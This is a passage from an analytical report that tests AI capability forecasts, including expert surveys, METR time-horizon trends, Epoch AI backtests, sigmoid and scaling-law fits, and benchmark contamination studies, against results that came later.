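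The panel's forecast for METR's time horizon looked too cautious within weeks. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a value of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May. Measured in doublings, that was almost nine-tenths of the rise the experts had expected by the end of December. The question is still open, but the experts' median will be right only if the record barely rises further this year.

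Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, registered more aggressive forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence on 14 January 2026. She had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark in 2025. For the end of 2026, her median forecasts were a 50% time horizon of 24 hours, a score of 169 on Epoch AI's capability index, and combined annualised revenue of $110 billion for the same three companies.

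Within weeks, Cotra thought the first of these was much too low. In her follow-up on Planned Obsolescence (2026), she explained that the trend since 2019 had implied slightly less than 20 hours, and that she had raised this to 24 because recent progress might be faster. Then METR, where she worked by then, estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. She did not take that number literally, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and ten months of the year remained. Her new guess was over 100 hours.

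The revision is large but close to an ordinary extrapolation. Going from 12 to 100 hours between the release of Opus 4.6 and the end of December takes about three doublings, or one every 107 days. That is between METR's doubling times since 2023 (131 days) and since 2024 (89 days). Keeping the forecast at 24 hours would have meant a single doubling in almost eleven months, slower than any of METR's fits. We may never know whether the new guess is right, because Cotra doubts that her colleagues can build long enough tasks in time.

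Cotra had also made ten forecasts about particular tasks. She thought five had about an 80% chance of being within reach of AI systems by the end of 2026, and five harder ones about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her verdicts as of 13 August:

| Field | Task given about 80% | Task given about 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Slay the Spire 2 like a top player: not done |
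| Logistics | Child's birthday party: unclear | Wedding for 100 guests: not done |
| Video | Coherent four-minute film: on track | Film of festival standard: not done |
| Making games | Simple visual novel: probably done | Ten-hour text adventure of high quality: not done |
| Mathematics | Hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad: done | Paper for a top journal or conference: ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. The Olympiad result is the most certain of the ten, because the contest took place in July and several AI systems earned full marks. Other results depend on judgement. The two AI models Cotra used to help with the scoring gave different verdicts on the birthday party. She counts the mathematics paper forecast as met "in spirit", a looser standard than the one she registered, because AI systems had settled more than a dozen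 open questions but several readers doubted that the systems could write up the work themselves.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027 and includes dated numerical predictions. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Across the 15 predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. The project prefers the 65% figure, which averages within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which it considers less central. That choice is reasonable, but the project made it after seeing the results.

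Some of the scenario's predictions were much more accurate than others. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, so the gain was less than a fifth of the one predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The accuracy of the time horizon forecast depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the project's forecasting model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on its published graph, which contained an error. The first figure is the better test of the model, but a strict rule for registered forecasts would use the second, because readers saw the published curve in April 2025.

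### Forecaster skill and the regularity of the trend

An accurate forecast supports a trend only if the forecaster used that trend to make it. In the 2025 survey, only a few dozen people explained their answers, and their methods varied. On Cybench, several based their forecasts on how hard the tasks seemed and didn't extrapolate from past scores. On RE-Bench, forecasters near the middle of the range relied more on earlier rates of improvement, but they extrapolated in different ways and got different answers. Some forecasts exceeded 1.82, the highest average score that the benchmark's designers thought possible. The median forecast was close to the actual result, but it didn't come from any single fitted line.

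Some of the respondents' reasons would hold even if the trend were an artifact. They expected fast progress on SWE-bench Verified partly because companies train their models specifically to do well on it. If scores had reached 88%, their forecast would have been right for a reason that has little to do with general capability.

The panel's median forecast for the 80% horizon at the end of December, 3.4 hours, was below the trend. If that horizon doubles every 196.5 days, METR's long-run figure for the 50% horizon, it grows from 1.5 hours in April to 3.7 hours by the end of December. If it doubles every 131 days, it reaches 5.8 hours. So if the panel's forecast proves too low, the error will be due to the panel's caution rather than the trend. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours, however, came directly from the trend with a small upward adjustment, so the surprise from Opus 4.6 is evidence about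 the trend itself and suggests a steeper slope.

Steinhardt checked his reasons more thoroughly than most forecasters. He had listed ways MATH scores might improve and estimated how much each would add. Most of these improvements happened and were about as large as he expected, but he had forgotten that larger models also train on more data. Getting the causes roughly right gives a forecaster better grounds for the next prediction than getting only the total right.

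Forecasters' accuracy on benchmarks also did little to settle their disagreement about when human-level AI will arrive. Those who expected it after 2030, the median forecast, predicted benchmark scores as well as those who expected it sooner, so the results gave no reason to prefer either group's date. The AI Futures Project observed that a naive reading would put human-level AI on track for 2030, because forecasters were about right on benchmark scores overall.

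The choice of questions also affected the results. AI Digest chose benchmarks related to AI research on which the best models still had plenty of room to improve, so a forecast of "no change" was easy to beat. Cotra notes that she picked her milestone tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI systems. That choice may explain some of the 30 to 50% by which progress exceeded her forecasts.

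Nearly all these questions are about the best published score, so the outcomes also depend on what companies and evaluators choose to publish. Many respondents expected companies to withhold high Cybench scores for fear of suggesting that their models had dangerous hacking ability. But Anthropic ran 39 of the tasks and reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32, which gave the 82% outcome. On RE-Bench, the outcome of 1.13 came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested, which would have made the forecast, already 0.03 too low, a larger underestimate.

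## Do fitted curves and scaling rules predict results that came later?

Forecasters mix trends with judgement, so their hits and misses are weak evidence about any single trend. A fitted curve is easier to judge because everyone who applies the same formula to the same data gets the same prediction, so a miss counts against the curve itself. Most tests of this kind are backtests, in which researchers fit a rule to early data and score it on later data that already existed when they chose the rule. They have usually seen the later data, so passing a backtest is weaker evidence about a rule than failing one.

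### How an expanding-window backtest works

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) backtests eight curves on four measures of AI capability. Two are Epoch AI's capability index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two for the study, one by combining individual questions from several mathematics benchmarks and one using WeirdML V2, a test in which a model has five attempts to submit working machine-learning code without outside tools.

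In the formulas below, y is the measure, t is the time in years since the first observation, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | constant pace |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest | a jump and a new pace |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two joined at a break chosen from the data | at most one change of pace |
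| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | slight acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | growth that feeds on itself |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | infinite capability at date t₀ |

The test then goes through the data in order:

1. Choose a first training window that gives each curve at least four or five data points. For the time horizon it ended in January 2024, for the capability index in June 2024, for mathematics in September 2024 and for WeirdML V2 in January 2025.
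2. Fit all eight curves using only the data in that window.
3. Compare each curve's predictions with the results of the following six months, and take the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared miss.
4. Add the next observation to the window, refit every curve and score it again.
5. When the data run out, average each curve's errors. The lowest average wins.

Epoch AI also computed errors for the next result alone and for three, nine and twelve months, but it chose six months as the main horizon beforehand. Otherwise, with eight curves and five horizons, it could have picked the horizon that favoured a preferred curve. It also repeated the analysis on four versions of the data, because companies now release models more often, which can look like faster progress. One version uses only the main numbered releases of three large developers, and another fills in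 a value for every day between records. The main conclusions held in all four.

An invented example shows which forecasts score well under this procedure. Suppose a measure rises by one point every half-year, from 0 to 4. After developers adopt a new training method, it rises by two points every half-year. One forecaster fits a single line to all the results so far, while another fits a separate line to the results from models trained with the new method.

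| Results so far | Next result | Single line predicts | Separate line predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6 | 5.0 | nothing, as it has no data |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 8 | 6.7 | nothing, as one point has no slope |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 | 10 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 12 | 10.6 | 12 |

The separate line is perfect once it has two points. But it doesn't predict the change itself, and the forecaster can use it only after noticing that the new method matters.

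### Separate lines for reasoning models

The new method in Epoch AI's study is reasoning, which means training a model to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted later results best on the capability index, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models start with a one-off jump and then improve two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

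On WeirdML V2, a single line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers have not trained models for such a restricted setting. Epoch AI also has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change of pace.

Epoch AI tested how firm the ranking was by removing one observation at a time, or a block of days in the daily data, and checking which curves then beat the original winner. It treats this as a rough guide, not a formal statistical test. Several of the accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the study doesn't establish how fast progress will be. Very different futures remain possible, because a quadratic and a hyperbola can give similar values for six months and then diverge widely.

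The evidence against a constant pace is stronger. On three of the four measures, a single line drawn through the data in early 2024 would have predicted later results that were too low, because the trend became steeper.

Part of the jump in time horizons may come from measuring tasks in human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* re-estimates how hard METR's tasks are for AI systems and finds that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, so the frontier crossed the easy range during the period when reasoning models appeared. The time scale can't be the whole explanation,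 because the capability index and the mathematics index also accelerated, and neither uses human time.

All three measures that accelerated lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models directly on the tasks. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

### A split that nobody could have drawn in time

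The first training windows for the time horizon and the capability index end before o1-preview came out. A forecaster then had no reasoning models to fit a line to, and no particular reason to group models by whether they were reasoning models. Even someone who expected a new training method could not have known how large the jump would be. An expanding window keeps later results out of each fit, but those results can still influence which curves the researchers choose to test.

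The split also requires the forecaster to know which kind of model will come next. This was a small problem by 2025, when a forecaster could reasonably assume that a reasoning model would set the next record, but it would have been a large one a year earlier. The boundary is also blurred, because developers began to use more computation for each answer and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at about the same time. Epoch AI acknowledges that its two categories are not cleanly divided.

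The piecewise line is a fairer comparison. It doesn't refer to any technology, and it finds its break using only the data in the window, with a criterion that rewards a closer fit and penalises extra parameters. A forecaster could have written that rule down in 2022. The piecewise line did worse than the reasoning split on three measures, probably in part because it can't detect a break until several results have come in after it.

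The backtest is therefore good evidence that the pace changed, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the change with this method. Later results can test whether the two lines predict well from now on. The study appeared on 16 April 2026, so the first six-month window wholly after publication closes on 16 October. For that window, the split is a forecast made in advance, as long as nobody changes the rule or the way of classifying models.

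### METR's exponential as a forecast

METR's first dataset, released in March 2025, showed the frontier time horizon doubling about every seven months (METR, 2026). Each model released since then tests whether that trend has held. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* notes that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max all had longer time horizons than the trend predicted.

To show the size of the misses, the table projects forward from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time. It starts with that model's 56-minute horizon on METR's original tasks and doubles it every 213 days.

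| Model (release date in 2025) | Predicted minutes | Measured minutes | Miss in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (16 April) | 66 | 94 | 0.51 |
| Grok 4 (9 July) | 87 | 109 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 (7 August) | 95 | 138 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (19 November) | 134 | 173 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November) | 136 | 289 | 1.09 |

The average miss is 0.56 doublings, compared with 1.40 for a forecast of no change, so the skill is 0.60. All five predictions are too low, but they all start from METR's measurement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If that measurement was 30% too low, the first four misses almost disappear. The curve was a useful forecast for 2025, though somewhat low.

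### A sigmoid with a ceiling of about 200 minutes

In February 2026 Ge and colleagues argued that the same data did not support exponential growth, even in the short term. The S-curve they fitted has the form

h = γ · σ(δ₁ · d + δ₂)

where h is the time horizon, d is the release date, and γ, δ₁ and δ₂ are numbers chosen to fit the data. Because σ never exceeds 1, γ is the ceiling, which is twice the horizon at the inflection point.

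Ge and colleagues date the inflection to 6 June 2025 but do not state the ceiling, which can be estimated from measurements on either side of that date. The best models had horizons of 94 minutes in April and 109 minutes in July, so the curve passed through roughly 100 minutes in June. Doubling this gives a ceiling of about 200 minutes (3 hours 20 minutes), a closer estimate than the earlier rough figure of four hours.

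The sigmoid's mean squared error of 27 means it typically missed a model's horizon by about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. But measuring errors in minutes gives the early models almost no weight. If a curve put GPT-2's horizon at 20 seconds when it was really 2 seconds, a tenfold error, the squared error would be 0.09, while a 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would produce a squared error of about 300. The fit therefore depended mainly on a handful of models from late 2024 and 2025, and the sigmoid had three adjustable parameters to match them.

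METR had already measured a horizon above the sigmoid's ceiling before the paper came out. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the fit, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the original tasks. That result alone did not refute the sigmoid, because METR's 95% interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes included 200.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, the date printed on the preprint. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval starting at 5.3 hours. METR had enlarged its task suite by then, so a ceiling derived from the old tasks isn't directly comparable with this estimate. The largest increase for any model that METR measured again was 55%, and raising the ceiling by that much gives 310 minutes (5.2 hours), just below the interval. In May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, about five times the original ceiling.

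The sigmoid's ceiling was too low, but the old exponential also failed to predict these results. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute horizon on the newer tasks doubles every seven months, it reaches about 185 minutes by the release of Opus 4.6. The sigmoid gave nearly the same forecast for that date, just under 200 minutes. The measured horizon was almost four times as high as either. As the earlier extrapolation to Opus 4.6 showed, only trends fitted to recent years came close.

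Ge and colleagues wrote that they did not aim to establish a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. Their stated aim was to show how fragile the existing forecasts were. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but keeps the disclaimer and calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. Their point about fragility has held up better than their curve, which had a lower error on past data but a large error on the next model.

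### Two S-curves multiplied together

The second model in the same paper has a different structure and needs a separate verdict. It treats a model's horizon as the product of its base ability and its ability to reason:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here base ability (b) and reasoning ability (r) each follow an S-curve over release dates, with r set to zero for models without reasoning training. Ge and colleagues estimate that base ability reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and that reasoning ability would reach its inflection point on 6 June 2026.

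They also prove a result about a simplified version, in which several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points multiply one another. Long before the first inflection, each curve grows exponentially, and their growth rates add up, so the product grows exponentially too. As each curve flattens, its contribution to the combined rate disappears, and after the last one flattens the product stops growing. A record that looks like one smooth exponential could therefore come from a few separate technologies arriving one after another, and it would continue only as long as new ones kept arriving.

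The product model had a mean squared error of 204 on past data, between those of the simple sigmoid and METR's exponential. It has more adjustable parameters than METR's curve, so Ge and colleagues do not present this as a rigorous comparison.

The model's forecast stays near METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. A rough calculation suggests that the fitted version's forecast was also too low. On the seven-month trend, the horizon in early June 2026 would be between four and five hours. Reasoning is then halfway up its S-curve, so further gains in reasoning can at most double the horizon, to about nine hours. Base ability might add a little more. A model with a horizon of at least 16 hours is hard to reconcile with that limit.

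The broader idea is much harder to test because, if growth continues, a supporter can say that another breakthrough has arrived. Ge and colleagues leave open whether one will. To turn the idea into a forecast, someone would have to specify in advance what counts as a breakthrough and how much each one may add. Even then, METR's tasks would help little, because they cannot measure reliably above 16 hours and so could not distinguish a plateau at 20 hours from steady growth past that point.

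### Predicting one score from others

Some rules leave the calendar out altogether. They predict a model's score on one test from the amount of computation used to train it, or from its scores on other tests. The usual compute-only rule is an S-curve:

score = σ(β · log C + α)

Predicting a model's score from C, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, works best within a family of models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes. It often fails across families because some developers get much better results from the same amount of computation. For example, Falcon 180B used 4.5 times as much computation as Llama 2 70B but scored 69.6% on the MMLU exams, compared with 69.8% for Llama 2 70B.

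Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, looked for a better predictor than log C, the logarithm of computation. They collected standard benchmark scores for 77 openly available models from 21 families and used principal component analysis to find the few weighted sums of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three sums captured about 97% of the variation, and the first captured nearly 80%. Within each family, these sums rise roughly linearly with log C. Ruan and colleagues then used the three sums in place of log C in the S-curve.

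In May 2024 they published the fitted formulas as predictions for models that did not exist yet. One of them concerns GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the prompt includes worked examples with reasoning steps:

score = σ(5.03·MMLU + 2.04·ARC-C − 0.10·HellaSwag + 0.96·Winogrande + 1.75·TruthfulQA − 2.39·XWinograd + 2.58·HumanEval − 4.77)

Each name stands for a model's score on that benchmark, from 0 to 1. With the scores that Ruan and colleagues list, the formula gives 16% for Llama 2 7B and 60% for Llama 2 70B. The individual weights are hard to interpret because scores on the benchmarks rise and fall together, so the fit can offset a higher weight on one benchmark with a lower weight on another. The negative weight on XWinograd, a language test, therefore doesn't mean that understanding language harms arithmetic.

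They fitted the formulas only to models trained with no more computation than Llama 2 7B. For arithmetic tasks where too many small models were already near perfect, they used a lower limit. By September 2024 they had results for 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, far larger than any model used in the fit. On the tasks they checked, the predictions were reasonably accurate, and better than those based on computation alone. Because they had fixed the formulas before the new models came out, this is better evidence than a backtest.

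However, the test covers only part of what a forecaster needs. It shows that the relationship between benchmarks stayed stable, but it doesn't show when a model with given scores will arrive. The formula also requires the new model's scores on seven or eight other benchmarks, so nobody can use it until the model exists. The compute-only rule is less accurate, but a developer can apply it before training begins.

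Ruan and colleagues also report misses:

- Their registered predictions for GSM8K without worked reasoning steps were somewhat off, though they followed the general direction.
- On a task that asks models to write words in the phonetic alphabet, the predicted curve did not match the observed one. They suspect that the standard benchmarks don't cover the skill.
- When they held out a larger share of models on AgentBench, a test of multi-step tasks, the formula underestimated the stronger models.

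The clearest failure comes from forecasts within a single model family. The forecasts extrapolated from smaller models to larger ones, on two language tasks for Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family and two arithmetic tasks for Meta's OPT family. In each family, the compute-only curve was accurate on one task and wrong on the other, and there was no rule for telling beforehand which task it would predict accurately. A developer that predicts its next model from its own smaller ones is in much the same position, although it may have more models to work with.

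### Predicting what a computing budget can buy

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ask a different question. Given the computation used to train a base model, what is the highest score that developers can realistically reach after further training? For each benchmark they draw a boundary that should lie above 98% of models with the same computing budget:

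boundary = y₀ + L · σ(a + β · log₁₀ C)

The boundary is fitted by minimizing a penalty called the pinball loss. A model that scores one point above the boundary adds 0.98 to the loss, and a model that scores one point below adds 0.02. The total is lowest when about 2% of models lie above the boundary.

Zhang and colleagues have good reason not to use the best score at each budget, because the expected maximum of a sample rises with the number of attempts even if the typical model never improves. A curve through the best scores would therefore reflect both progress and the number of models trained. The frontier series has the same weakness. A single odd result can also distort the maximum. One small model, which its maker named "Benchmaxx", scored 48% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, while the next best model built on the same base scored 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not try to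 establish why the gap was so large.

They sorted thousands of openly available models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, fitted the boundary to one period and tested it on the next. Unlike an expanding window, this forgets the older data each time. Their main measure is the coverage error:

coverage error = share of later models on or below the boundary − 0.98

On four of six benchmarks, which test knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the error stayed within 2 percentage points. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem, because the boundary is meant to have 98% of models below it, so the error can't exceed +2 points. Even a useless boundary set at a perfect score would stay within that range. An error of −2 points means that 4% of models beat the boundary, twice the intended share.

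The pinball loss penalises a boundary that is far too high, so it is a better guide to skill. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the S-curve's loss on later models was 0.00493, compared with 0.00623 for a flat boundary that does not vary with computation. By the formula used for forecasts, the S-curve has a skill of 0.21 relative to the flat boundary. Knowing the computing budget helps, but much of the boundary's success comes from the best scores changing little from one period to the next.

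Zhang and colleagues also tested each boundary only on budgets that appeared in both periods, so the results support predictions about later models of familiar size but don't test predictions about much larger ones. They also checked 2,400 models missing from the original leaderboard, some released as late as March 2026. The old boundaries still lay above the best results on most benchmarks. This suggests that the boundaries remained valid for about a year, although a boundary can also stay above every result because it was set too high.

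The main exception was the hardest level of MATH, where newer models kept exceeding the boundary fitted to older ones, mostly at large computing budgets. In a related fit based on model size instead of computation, the attainable score on these problems for models with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exams, it rose from 15% to 52%. Developers now train small models on much more data, which may explain why the attainable MMLU-Pro score rose at a fixed size but hardly changed at a fixed computing budget. On MATH, it rose at a fixed computing budget too.

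Further training of the base model also makes a much larger difference on MATH than on MMLU-Pro, and C excludes most of that training. When developers find a better method, the same compute budget produces a higher score and the old curve no longer fits. Zhang and colleagues expect any such advance to show up as too many new models above the boundary, so users of the rule would learn of the change only after those models had beaten its predictions.

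## Does the trend hold on tasks written after it was found?

A fitted curve can keep predicting a benchmark's scores correctly just because developers keep training their models for that benchmark. Fresh tasks help rule this out, but lower scores on them are hard to interpret, because the old scores may have been inflated or the new tasks may be harder.

### Three ways to get fresh tasks

- New items made by the old recipe. Researchers repeat the original procedure as closely as they can, so the new items should be about as hard as the old ones. The weak point is the recipe, because small differences in how people apply it can change the scores a lot.
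- Items dated after a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Contests, exams and software projects supply these continually and cheaply. Their difficulty can drift from year to year, and they stop being fresh once developers train newer models on them.
- An enlarged suite. The builder adds tasks to an existing set and measures the models again. This shows how much the trend depends on the choice of tasks, but the old tasks are still in the set and still affect the result.

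With any of these designs, researchers have to run models of different ages on the fresh tasks, because a drop in one model's score is evidence about that score but not about the slope of the trend.

### How a growing gap steepens a trend

Let the gap be a model's score on the old tasks minus its score on the fresh ones. Then:

measured slope = slope on fresh tasks + rate at which the gap grows

Suppose the best score on the old tasks rises from 60 to 90 in two years. The table shows two possible results on fresh tasks.

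| | Start | Two years later | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 60 | 90 | 15 |
| Fresh tasks, case A | 55 | 85 | 15 |
| Gap, case A | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Fresh tasks, case B | 58 | 74 | 8 |
| Gap, case B | 2 | 16 | 7 |

In case A, the models always score 5 points lower on fresh tasks, so the slope doesn't change. In case B, the gap starts out smaller, but its growth accounts for 7 of the 15 points gained each year. Whether the trend holds therefore depends on how much the gap grows over time, rather than on its size at any one time.

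The relation is arithmetic, so it holds whatever makes the gap grow. The cause could be training on the old tasks, or it could be the percentage scale, because scores can't go below 0 or above 100. Suppose no model has trained on the old tasks, and the fresh tasks are one unit harder on the S-curve used for capability indices. A weak model might score 5% on the old tasks and 2% on the fresh ones, a middling model 50% and 27%, and a strong model 95% and 88%. The gap grows from 3 points to 23 and then shrinks to 7, although the difference in difficulty stays the same.

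### New photographs for an old test

The classic experiment with the old-recipe design comes from image recognition. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images on which researchers had competed for almost ten years. For ImageNet, the team took 10,000 new photographs from the same website as the original set and from a similar period, and hired workers on the same platform to pick out the images that matched each label.

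Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet drop equaled about five years of progress. But gains on the original images carried over to the new ones. From AlexNet, an early neural network, to the best model in the study, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the original ImageNet images and 28.2 on the new ones, so the gap shrank from 12.5 points to 10.7. Across all the models, each point gained on the original images came with about 1.1 points on the new ones for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If researchers had mostly been tuning their models to the original images, both figures should have been below 1.

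Much of that 1.7 arises because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Recht and colleagues found that their data fitted better on a probit scale, which converts each accuracy to the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve and so has no upper or lower limit. The weakest of the CIFAR-10 models they list fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, and the strongest from 98.4% to 95.5%. On the probit scale, both drops are 0.45. On ImageNet, the drop is 0.31 for AlexNet and 0.36 for the best model, a difference about the size of the sampling error. The gap therefore stayed roughly constant on this scale, which is evidence that the trend wasn't a product of overfitting but gives little reason to think that newer models coped better with new images.

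The drop in accuracy probably came from how the new images were selected. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of photographs, differing only in how many workers had to agree that an image fitted its label. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original set in one version, 3.2 points lower in another and 2.1 points higher in the third, which used the images that workers chose most often. All three sets had correct labels. Recht and colleagues couldn't rule out that years of reusing the test had lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount, but a constant loss would not change the slope.

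### New problems for a school mathematics test

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) applied the same design to language models. The team built GSM1k, a new set of problems designed to match GSM8K, an existing set of school mathematics problems. Human writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones with a similar number of steps, without help from any language model. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,205 remained after this check, a quality audit and a final selection that matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8K.

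The team also checked whether the new problems were comparable to the old ones. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. A model's drop on the new set is therefore probably not due to harder questions.

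Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every model size. The best models of the time hardly dropped. This matters most for the frontier series, because a gap that ends near zero can't have grown much along the way. Even the overfitted models had real ability. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

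Memorised answers explain only part of the gaps. Zhang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.36 between a model's gap and how readily it generates the text of the old test. One of the most overfitted models did not generate that text readily, and the researchers suspect that its training data included the right chains of reasoning but not the problems themselves. Developers can also collect training data that resembles a benchmark. A twin set is poor at detecting this, because practice on problems in the style of GSM8K helps just as much on new problems in the same style. GSM1k matches GSM8K closely enough for a fair comparison, but for the same reason its results are little guide to performance on other kinds of mathematics.

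The International Mathematical Olympiad provides more recent evidence in mathematics. Its problems are new every July, so the gold-medal results of 2025 and the full marks of 2026 can't have come from memorised answers. But six problems a year are far too few to estimate a slope, and the contest's difficulty varies.

### Coding problems with dates

Software projects steadily produce dated tasks as people report bugs and others fix them. *SWE-rebench* (2025) collects these tasks automatically and flags results that include tasks dated before the tested model's release. It runs every model five times with the same surrounding software.

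Dates alone don't separate memory from difficulty. *AlgoBench* (2026) tested GPT-4o on programming problems published between 2020 and 2024 and also on altered versions of the same problems. The scores on the altered versions follow from the two published columns:

| Year of problem | Original version | Altered version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 82.4% | 44.2% | 38.2 points |
| 2024 | 63.8% | 40.7% | 23.1 points |

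GPT-4o scored 18.6 points lower on the newer problems. The gap between its scores on the original and altered versions was smaller for these problems, which accounts for 15.1 of those points and fits the idea that the model remembered many of the older ones. But GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and can have seen few of that year's problems, and the gap for them was still 23 points, probably because the altered versions are harder. The comparison covers one model at one time, so it shows that old problems can inflate a model's score, but not whether they inflate newer models' scores more.

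Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to hold difficulty constant by disguising old tasks. They took SWE-bench Verified and reworded the problem descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it, while keeping what the programs do the same. A class called QuerySet, for example, might become LedgerSuite. Scores fell for all four models they tested:

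| Model | Original | Disguised | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the clearest signs of leakage) | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Renaming did most of the damage in the three models for which they tested each change separately, and rewording the description did almost none.

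If the disguise only removed an unfair advantage, it should make no difference on code the model has never seen. Chen and colleagues therefore ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 SWE-rebench tasks from after its release, and it scored 17.27% both with and without the disguise. This is the right check, but it is weak because the model solved only 19 tasks. Losing the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have meant solving four or five fewer, and chance could hide a change that small. Human programmers also benefit from knowing a popular library well, so not all of the score lost on SWE-bench Verified was illegitimate. Four models of similar age provide little evidence about the slope, though the one with the highest score lost the least.

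*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on the slope because it compares models released over several years. It looks for existing tasks whose solutions a model had probably not seen, by testing whether the model had trained on a software project and whether the fix was still in the project's code shortly before the training cutoff. Removing the suspect tasks lowered the overall score on SWE-bench Verified by 42.5% for models from 2023, but by only 5.2% for models from 2025.

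These drops are relative, which exaggerates the change. The best 2025 submission fell from 78.8% on all the tasks to 74.7% on the filtered ones, a drop of 4.1 points. If a 2023 model scored 5%, for illustration, a relative drop of 42.5% would be only about 2 points. The gap would then have grown slightly in percentage points, even though it shrank in relative terms. The slope would barely change, because the gain would be about 74 points on all the tasks and about 72 on the filtered ones.

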